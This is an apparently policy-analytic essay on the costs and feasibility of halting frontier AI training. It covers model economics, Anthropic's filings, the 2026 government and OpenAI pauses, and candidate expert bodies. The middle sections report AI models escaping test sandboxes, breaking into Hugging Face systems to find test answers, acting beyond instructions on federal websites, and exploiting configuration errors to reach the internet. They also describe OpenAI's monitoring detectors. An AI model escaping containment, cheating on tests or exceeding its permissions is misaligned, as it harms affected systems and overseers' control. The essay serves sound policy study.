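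A low estimate of AI's economic gains could count for or against a halt. If the gains are small because companies are slow to adopt AI, they would be slow to adopt new models too, and a halt would cost little for several years. If the gains are small because AI still fails at too much of the work, larger gains require better models. Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

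All four estimates predate the models of late 2026, so a halt now would preserve more capable AI than any of them considered.

### How much of the fall in cost depends on new models

New models also do old tasks for less money. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For some scores, the cost has fallen much faster. In the less than 18 months after January 2025, the cost of getting 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

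In a newer example, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). If training had stopped just before Sol, people who needed that level of ability would still be paying nearly seven times as much per task.

But prices also fall because chips improve, engineers find faster ways to run the same model, and sellers accept lower profits. *The Price of Progress* separates some of these causes. It limits the effect of changing profits by using only open-weight models, which any cloud company can host, and then removes the effect of cheaper hardware. Better methods account for the remaining improvement of about threefold a year, out of a total fall in price of five- to tenfold.

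The difference for users would grow quickly. Suppose a task costs $10 today and its price falls fivefold a year. After two years, it would cost 40 cents. Without the threefold improvement from methods, the price would fall only about 1.7-fold a year (5 ÷ 3), and the task would still cost $3.60.

A halt would not remove all of the threefold improvement, though. Some of it comes from better software for running existing models. Much of the rest comes from training smaller models to do what larger ones once did, which takes far less compute than a frontier run. Under a limit like California's 10²⁶ FLOP, most of this work could continue. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, developers could still train small models on the outputs of existing large ones, but the cost of matching the best models would probably fall more slowly. That decline might slow even without a halt because, as Epoch AI points out,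 a model probably needs to be a certain size to have a given ability.

Chips improve whether or not anyone trains a new model. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work, which would benefit old models too. MIRI's treaty would also prevent part of this gain because it restricts research.

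### Whether serving old models pays for itself

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the filing American companies must make before selling shares to the public. In the first half of the year, it spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the compute spending went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

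In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. Revenue was almost seven times that cost, a much higher ratio than a year earlier. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that in 2025 inference cost $2.7 billion, on revenue of $4.5 billion, and training cost another $4.1 billion.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the half-year, excluding pay in shares and some other items. If stopping research had saved the roughly $6.5 billion spent on compute that did not serve customers, the profit would have been about $8.2 billion, or half of revenue. Anthropic could then have halved its prices and still broken even, if customers had used Claude just as much. This rough calculation somewhat overstates the saving, because part of the $6.5 billion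 pays for Anthropic's own use of Claude, and existing models would still need some retraining.

Anthropic would keep its customers only if the halt also covered its rivals. OpenRouter's customers move quickly to newer models, so a company that stopped training new models while its rivals continued would lose much of the income that makes its old models profitable.

Even in a worldwide halt, frontier developers' profits would probably shrink. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In an earlier review of its findings, Epoch AI argued that a company with a fixed level of capability would find it hard to keep a market advantage. If the halt let open-weight developers finish catching up, anyone with enough chips could offer similar capability, and competition would push prices towards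 the cost of running the models, which would hurt Anthropic's shareholders and benefit its customers.

Anthropic may not be typical. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion and its costs at $34 billion. The cost figure does not separate research from other spending, so it does not show whether OpenAI loses money on serving its models. OpenAI also has hundreds of millions of free users, and in a halt it would have to fund their use through advertising or subscriptions, or limit it more tightly.

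Research spending also covers much more than frontier training. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $2 billion on inference in 2024. It estimated that only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments and for models that OpenAI never released. A cap on the size of each run would leave many of those experiments legal, so companies would save less than the accounts suggest and methods would keep improving.

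### Contracts that assume growth

In November 2026 Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the filing. Revenue had risen to $17 billion, but the company had an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity reserved for years. The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value.

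The same filing disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy or lease, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The total includes $213.8 billion for arrangements that Anthropic could terminate or that will begin only if certain conditions hold. The remaining commitments, about $680 billion, are harder to cancel. Some contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that Anthropic pays for the capacity even if it does not use it. Contracts without a fixed price could add $150 billion to $175 billion.

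These sums are large even for a company growing this fast. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. Its commitments for the 12 months from 30 September come to $69.8 billion, before it pays any staff. From then until the end of 2030, they average about $116 billion a year, roughly 1.7 times current revenue. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could cover a shortfall for a while. But in the filing, Anthropic warns investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

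A halt would not necessarily stop that growth, since many businesses have barely begun to use existing models. On OpenRouter, market growth offset most of what old models lost to newer ones. But Anthropic attributes its recent growth to new models and products. It also says that contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

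Investors expect much more than the commitments require. In October they were expected to value Anthropic at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, more than 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Hardly anyone would pay that for a company that could only keep selling its present models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's central plan as having AI improve its own successors, and says that, according to the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A halt would forbid the training that this plan depends on.

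### Sunk capital on both sides of the line

Green and colleagues advise campaigners to oppose new oil fields rather than working ones, because nobody has yet sunk capital into a planned field. The physical part of this argument applies quite well to AI. Companies have already paid to train existing models, and a worldwide halt would let them earn money from those models for longer. Their data centres would also stay useful because they can switch from training new models to serving old ones, whereas an oil platform can produce only from the fields within its reach.

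Demand would have to grow to use the compute freed by a halt to training. If Anthropic had used all its compute in the first half of 2026 to serve customers, it could have handled about 3.7 times as much usage (8.9 ÷ 2.4). Its serving costs rose by 135% in a year, and if they kept rising at that rate, customers would need all that capacity after about 18 months. Demand might grow more slowly without new models, although lower prices would encourage it.

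Owners could also rent spare capacity to others. Epoch AI finds that the frontier companies do not use most of the world's AI compute, so there are other potential customers. But their use is growing faster than that of the industry as a whole. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If several companies tried to rent out spare chips at once, rental prices would drop sharply.

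The political part of the argument carries over badly because the next AI model has many more defenders than a planned oil field. Before anyone has designed the model, companies have signed contracts for the data centres where it will be trained, suppliers have borrowed money to build them, and shareholders have paid for the profits it may bring. Some of those shareholders are very large companies. Amazon, for example, reported a quarterly gain of $12.3 billion, mainly from its stake in Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

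Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud companies will together spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure is well above the $570 billion that the IEA expected companies worldwide to invest in oil and gas in 2025. Not all of this cloud spending is for AI, and much of what the companies build could serve existing models. But they would all have reason to lobby against a halt that made their newest data centers less profitable.

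Jackdaw shows how hard it is to refuse a project once its backers have paid for it, and backers have already paid for much of the capacity for future AI models. A government that wanted to limit these losses would do better to act before companies signed more contracts than to wait until a particular model approached a threshold. It could also release companies from existing commitments, but chip makers, builders or taxpayers would then have to bear the loss.

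A fall in share prices is not the same as a loss to society. If a halt cut Anthropic's value by $1 trillion because competition drove down the price of using existing models, much of that trillion would go to customers as savings. Society would lose the useful things that new models would have done, and the value of data centres that nobody could put to another use. A crash could do further damage if lenders had relied on rising valuations, and it would be worst if the halt came without warning.

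### The cost in medicine and science

The best case against a halt rests on discoveries that productivity studies do not count. Those studies estimate how much faster people could do their current jobs. They leave out the possible effects of AI finding treatments that people would otherwise not find for decades.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argued that millions of copies of an AI more capable than any then in existence could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. If this is even partly right, a halt would lead to more deaths as well as economic losses. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a five-year halt delayed medical advances by five years, and that these advances would prevent one death in ten. The delay would then result in 30 million more deaths (60 million × 0.1 × 5).

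Supporters of a halt can reply that medical progress takes more than intelligence. A model can propose a drug in minutes, but doctors still have to give it to patients and wait for the results. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that physical research will advance less than digital research by 2030. It adds that success in digital work would create strong incentives to get past the bottlenecks in physical research, so they would not hold progress back indefinitely.

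Much medical AI would also be unaffected, since specialised models such as tumour detectors need very little compute and MIRI's draft makes exceptions for medicine. Scientists could keep using current general models, which are much better than the ones in the productivity studies. This reply is weaker for a general-purpose system that could run a whole research programme. Its value to medicine would come from the same broad ability that makes MIRI want to prevent it, so a medical exemption could not easily cover it.

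The other reply is that a halt might also save lives by reducing the risk of catastrophe. Thirty million deaths would be about 0.4% of the roughly 8 billion people alive. If a five-year halt lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than it lost. MIRI's researchers think the danger is many times greater than that. Someone who considers the danger negligible, or who expects a halt to move training to a less careful country, would reach the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. The invented numbers also cover only people alive today, and including future generations would make preventing extinction far more important.

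The economic loss from a halt grows faster than its length. Suppose new models would have added one percentage point a year to growth. Output would be about 1% lower than it would otherwise have been in the first year, 2% lower in the second, and so on. In total, a five-year halt would cost about 15% of one year's output, a ten-year halt about 55%, and a twenty-year halt about 210%. On those numbers, the five-year first term that Finke proposes would cost about a quarter as much as a ten-year halt.

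## The halts of 2026: what stopped and what kept running

Nobody has tried a five- or ten-year halt to frontier training, but parts of the industry stopped for days or weeks during 2026. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two finished models. OpenAI then interrupted its own training in July, after a security incident, and again in September. In each case, someone had to decide which work was too dangerous to continue.

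| | Who decided | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | US Commerce Department | Use of Anthropic's two most capable models | 18 days | Use of Anthropic's other models |
| July to August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Customer products and some other research |
| July to August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same, and later smaller training runs |
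| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | About 11 days | Work on less capable models |

### June: the government withdraws two finished models

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had launched the models three days earlier, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026). The order relied on export controls. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreign customers living there and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

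US officials had distinguished between Americans and foreigners, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to play down the problem, but its broader objection is hard to dismiss. It suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so if one narrow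 jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, hardly any new model could stay on the market.

Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. In late June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), which the German broadcaster DW described as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) describes the standoff as lasting 18 days.

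The June order was the reverse of "no new fields". It stopped the use of finished models, and Anthropic's statement mentions no restriction on training new ones. A company in that position could keep building a successor while its best product was switched off, although foreign researchers who lost access to the models might have worked more slowly.

The order also shows that an existing model may have much less protection than a working oil field. On the day the letter arrived, Anthropic withdrew a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It could not have done this with an open-weight model.

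The disruption was probably smaller than it would have been for an older model, because customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5 and could return to the Claude models they had used the week before.

### July and August: OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning

In July, during tests of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models escaped the isolated computers they were supposed to work on. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, largely to look for answers to the tests. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

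OpenAI first stopped some uses of its models. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet, then examined these tasks one by one before allowing them to restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

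*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety concerns. Work on customer products continued. OpenAI wrote that the July incident had not affected customers' data or the availability of its services.

Halting reinforcement learning makes sense because models run programs and use tools at this stage, so one that looks for shortcuts can do serious damage during training. In pre-training, a model only predicts text. OpenAI's post of 18 August does not mention a halt to pre-training.

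A rule that stopped training and left inference alone would not have covered the July break-in, which happened during tests of models whose parameters were not changing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does trace some of the behaviour to earlier training runs, in which attempts to cheat and to communicate without permission had become more common. But in the first hours, OpenAI decided what to stop based on what a model could reach, whether the model was being trained or only tested.

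### Which ban would have prevented the July incident

The model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had built for internal research and never intended to release, so a ban on new releases would have made no difference.

A ban on larger training runs might not have helped either. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models. If a government had capped training at Sol's size, OpenAI could probably still have trained the research model.

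A complete halt to new frontier training, imposed early enough, would have kept the research model from being built. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part on a smaller scale, reproducing one of the attacks and copying some private test data to a public page. People could have kept using it under a rule that exempted existing models.

That is less alarming than it sounds, because OpenAI was running both models without the safeguards that surround its products. It later tested how often a model would attack the systems around it, and the rate fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. The company measured this itself, after the event, but the result is a reason to leave customer products on while stopping research. The same model can be much safer in one setting than in another, and a cutoff based on date, compute or tested ability ignores the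 setting.

OpenAI did withdraw one existing model, a research model whose weights it quarantined so that people and programs inside the company could not keep using it as before. This was far easier than withdrawing a popular product because nobody outside the company had a copy or depended on it.

### What OpenAI required before restarting

The conditions for restarting mostly concerned security and monitoring. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and cut connections to the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

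The monitoring can trigger a halt. Detectors check the model's internal activity with every token it produces and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these find that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, they alert the staff on duty. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

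Such a pause applies to a single run and depends on what the model has done. It can begin in the middle of training, long before anyone has calculated the final FLOP or finished capability tests. But it works only if the detectors flag the problem, and by then the model has already misbehaved. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, and this use is ongoing, unlike two weeks of lost training.

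The largest run, meant for a future version of Astra, stayed on hold for longer. This part of the halt came closest to "no new fields", because OpenAI kept preparing Astra for release while it held back work on its successor. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the run restarted on 28 August, 38 days after the company disclosed its part in the July incident. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at that point.

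### A model crosses the threshold

Astra was a separate reason for caution. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

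Forlini writes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development when a model reached this level, to allow time for further safeguards. OpenAI confirmed the finding 25 days after first raising the possibility. In the same announcement, it said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release and that it planned to make the model available soon. It would limit access to the most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers.

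The one time a leading developer announced that a model had passed its highest danger threshold, the result was a delay of weeks and a set of conditions. That fits a threshold designed to trigger more scrutiny and stronger protection, but it is little evidence that a company will stop at its own capability threshold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time.

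The tests of Astra raise a problem for any rule based on dates. OpenAI recreated the kind of situation that led to the July incident by giving models extremely hard hacking tasks and planting tempting targets in the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

If those results hold in ordinary use, a halt just before Astra would have left people with a less capable model that was also less likely to respect limits. A new oil field produces much the same oil as an old one, but a developer can train a new model to behave better than the last. The evidence is weak because OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to respect security restrictions and designed the tests after it knew what had gone wrong. Astra might also have recognised that it was being tested.

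### September: a wider halt

OpenAI stopped again less than a month after restarting its large run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The agents did not appear to have revealed any private information.

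The immediate cause was another containment failure, in which an internal research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The reports give conflicting dates. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a story in The Verge, dates the halt itself from 20 September. KSL's date may be a misprint for the 20th. If 2 September is correct, OpenAI let its most capable models keep training for more than two weeks after the breach.

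This halt was broader than the one in the summer. According to SnipVote, it covered all training and evaluation of OpenAI's top models, as well as inference with tool use. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

Reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, about 11 days after the halt began and six days after it was announced. OpenAI cut off its frontier training from the internet. On 23 October, it described this change in *Securing our frontier model training environment* and said it would keep the restriction in place until it judged other safeguards adequate.

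The need for that restriction became clearer when OpenAI had its own models look for ways to reach the internet. After July, it had left a few connections open for services such as logging and identity checks. The models found weaknesses in nearly all of these services that gave them a limited route to the internet, according to *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

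A company can stop releasing models without stopping training for long. On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Training restarted a few days later, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

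### What "pacing" would restrict

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the programmer and writer Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that both companies endorsed the letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI helped shape its wording.

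The signatories want Washington to back international work on the technology and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argue that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not call for a stop or a pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) similarly describes the request as one for tools to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary.

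Taken literally, the letter's central request would not restrict anything yet, because it contains no compute threshold, capability level or date. A company can use "no new oil and gas fields" to identify which projects to drop today, but nobody could tell from the request whether a particular training run should go ahead.

The words "automated AI development" also suggest a limit based on what models are used for, rather than on whether they are new. The signatories are mainly worried about AI that does the work of building better AI, and models already in use can do part of that work. Slowing this work might therefore mean limiting how much research companies hand over to their existing models, among other uses, though ordinary customers might not notice. A rule that exempted existing models from all restrictions would leave out some of the activity that the signatories want to control.

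Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gave a more concrete account of the idea when OpenAI announced its August pause. According to Axios, she thinks pacing means companies taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than a fixed delay. On this account, training would continue as long as safety kept up. It is hard to settle what counts as keeping up and who decides.

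The signatories acknowledge that no company can realistically slow down by itself. State politicians put more of the responsibility on the companies. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately. The companies would work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for more capable systems. This sets a condition for ending the arrangement, but there is no common scale for comparing progress on safety with progress on capabilities.

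By late September, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. The employees were waiting for the government to make a coordinated slowdown possible, while the state lawmakers wanted the companies to begin without the government. President Trump had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

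### Why a halt of weeks is a poor guide to a halt of years

In 2026, OpenAI held back its largest training run for weeks while its customers kept using its products, so a developer can stop at least some frontier training without switching off existing AI. OpenAI used the time to move staff to security, safety and alignment.

They say much less about whether those products would keep their value for years. Customers had no time to notice a model's knowledge going out of date, and they had every reason to expect a successor soon. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. The highest score on Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, so even if all frontier progress had stopped on those days, the loss would have been about one point:

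14 × 25 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.96

Most of the industry carried on. On 14 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios concluded that "neither is stopping", although both companies were taking precautions.

Competition makes a long halt by one company expensive. On OpenRouter, a typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue in about 12 weeks. At that rate, the old model would lose about 11% of its remaining share for every two extra weeks without a successor (1 − 0.5^(2 ÷ 12)), and about 27% over a delay of 38 days. OpenAI's own customers probably move more slowly, but the company was preparing to go public and also had investors to consider.

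Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior people in safety and ethics had already left. He expected the length of such pauses to depend on the market and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

OpenAI's halts also had a different purpose from a ban on new frontier models. The company wanted to repair its training environment and gather more evidence that its models would behave before continuing. Similarly, an oil company can shut down a platform after an accident and reopen it with better valves without accepting that the world needs no new fields. Someone who thinks the danger lies in the next model's abilities, rather than in the security of its training environment, would have wanted the large run to stay on hold after 28 August.

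The halts also gave outsiders little practice in checking whether a company has really stopped. Green and colleagues favour a ban on new oil permits partly because other governments can see when somebody breaks it. OpenAI announced the two-week pause in August only after it had ended, and published its detailed account of the October restart 22 days after the restart. OpenAI expects to pause again. If it announced each halt at the start, named the runs affected and let independent evaluators confirm both the stop and the restart, the next halt could also test the inspections that a longer one would need.

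## Expert bodies and surveys: who could declare a line for AI

OpenAI decided for itself when its 2026 halts began and ended. An industry-wide halt would need a judge that rival companies and governments trusted. For oil, that judge was an agency that neither owned fields nor campaigned against them.

### Why people listened to the IEA

The IEA's finding drew its authority from four things. Governments had founded the agency. Its data and models were already widely used, and *Fossil fuel use ‘will peak by 2025’ if countries meet climate pledges* (Evans, 2021) describes its annual outlook as one of the most influential contributions to the climate and energy debate. The net-zero goal was not the agency's own; by September 2021, 53 countries and the EU had pledged to reach it. Finally, oil importers had set up the agency to protect their supplies, and its conclusion seemed at odds with that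 purpose.

The goal was less firmly adopted than one might infer from the number of pledges. The IEA calculated that the pledges covered less than 20% of the emission cuts needed to keep a 1.5°C path within reach. The agency itself came to the goal late. In 2019 it wrote that 1.5°C would "pose challenges that would be very difficult and very expensive to surmount", but two years later its outlook mentioned the NZE more than any other scenario.

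Several bodies already assess AI for governments or the public. They include the *International AI Safety Report*, a new scientific panel at the United Nations (UN), national institutes such as Britain's AISI, and independent groups such as Epoch AI and METR.

| | Created by governments | Own data or models | Agreed goal to work from | Would "no new frontier models" surprise people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
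| IEA (on oil fields) | Yes | Yes | Net zero by 2050 | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yes | No, it reviews research | None | Not much |
| UN panel | Yes | No, it reviews research | None | Somewhat |
| National institutes | Yes, one country each | Yes, partly secret | None | Somewhat |
| Epoch AI and METR | No | Yes | None | Not much |

### The two international bodies

The *International AI Safety Report* assembles evidence on general-purpose AI, under a mandate from world leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The British government commissioned it, according to the IISD, and AISI provides the secretariat. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, published in February, with full discretion over its content. They make no specific policy recommendations. Twenty-nine countries each nominated an adviser. The 29 include China but not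 the United States, where most leading developers are based.

The UN panel has a broader remit than the *International AI Safety Report*, which concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The panel also covers AI's opportunities and its wider impacts. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or institution. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, based on existing research, and may add shorter briefs. Their work excludes military AI, so their findings would not cover a frontier model that a defence ministry trained for its own use, although such a model could be as dangerous as a commercial one.

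The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident, and in November it published one on how countries can benefit from AI. Its next annual report is due in May 2027.

Neither body is allowed to tell governments to stop frontier training, but the IEA's key sentence was not a recommendation either. It described one pathway. A non-prescriptive panel could likewise report that, in a pathway with a certain level of risk, companies train no new frontier models. However, governments have not given the panel a level of risk to use, and under its terms of reference it reviews research rather than building its own scenarios. The General Assembly may revise those terms during a review at the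 session that opens in September 2027.

The panel's legitimacy is also disputed. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the US government later objected to how the UN had chosen the members. The Inquirer quotes the US refusal to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies lose authority unless they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

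The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two bodies would count for less than agreement between two unconnected ones. Bengio is also well known for warning about catastrophic risk, so a call from either body for limits would surprise few people. The UN panel has the advantage that its work is supposed to help developing countries build up their use of AI. A finding that they could do so without new frontier models would be a little like the IEA's.

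### National institutes and independent groups

Governments' own evaluators can see more than an international panel can. AISI tests frontier models with their safeguards off, as it did with Mythos 5. It can advise British ministers, but it cannot set rules, and other governments don't have to accept its results.

The US government has more leverage over the leading companies, but it publishes less. In the summer of 2026 it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at first, so that it could assess the model's capabilities, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A month later, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the government had since announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI and decided not to release it. A secret test may be enough to decide whether to delay one model. Unlike the IEA's published scenarios, it cannot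 give investors, courts and campaigners numbers to check and argue over.

Epoch AI and METR publish a great deal, and no government mandate restricts what they can recommend. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported on how six models performed on its own office work, and METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research. Their data are the closest AI equivalent to the IEA's records of oil and gas fields. But METR's most informative evidence came from Anthropic itself, which redacted most of it. The IEA also relies on a private firm, Rystad, for field data, but Rystad does not own the fields.

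### What experts thought of thresholds in 2024

No large survey has asked experts whether frontier training should stop while existing models stay in use. The closest is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Of the 379 experts invited, mostly from OECD.AI's network, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In a separate public consultation, open from late July to 1 October, 45 people answered broader questions in their own words.

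The survey's terms differ slightly from those used elsewhere. A "capability threshold" paired an ability with adequate safeguards, so a company could pass the threshold and continue if it added those safeguards. A "red line" was an ability that no safeguards could make acceptable, which is closer to what a ban would need.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| If a model crosses a red line, the company should pause development | 1.27 |
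| Regulators should not use compute alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be red lines | 1.01 |
| If a model passes a capability threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards, it should pause | 0.83 |
| Compute thresholds should pick out models for closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| There should be compute thresholds | 0.28 |
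| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Experts disagreed most about whether to have compute thresholds at all. Those from companies slightly opposed using compute to pick out models for scrutiny (−0.17), while the rest favoured it (0.79). Basing the threshold on the compute used to train existing models, which is close to a rule of "no larger training runs", ranked near the bottom of nine suggested ways to justify a threshold.

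The ratings give little support to a fixed FLOP limit of the kind MIRI proposes. They give more support to stopping when a system reaches a dangerous ability, but participants also agreed (1.21) that capability thresholds are hard to set because current tests are weak. Participants were nearly neutral (0.46) about checking a system against thresholds before training begins, which is when a rule against new models would have to apply.

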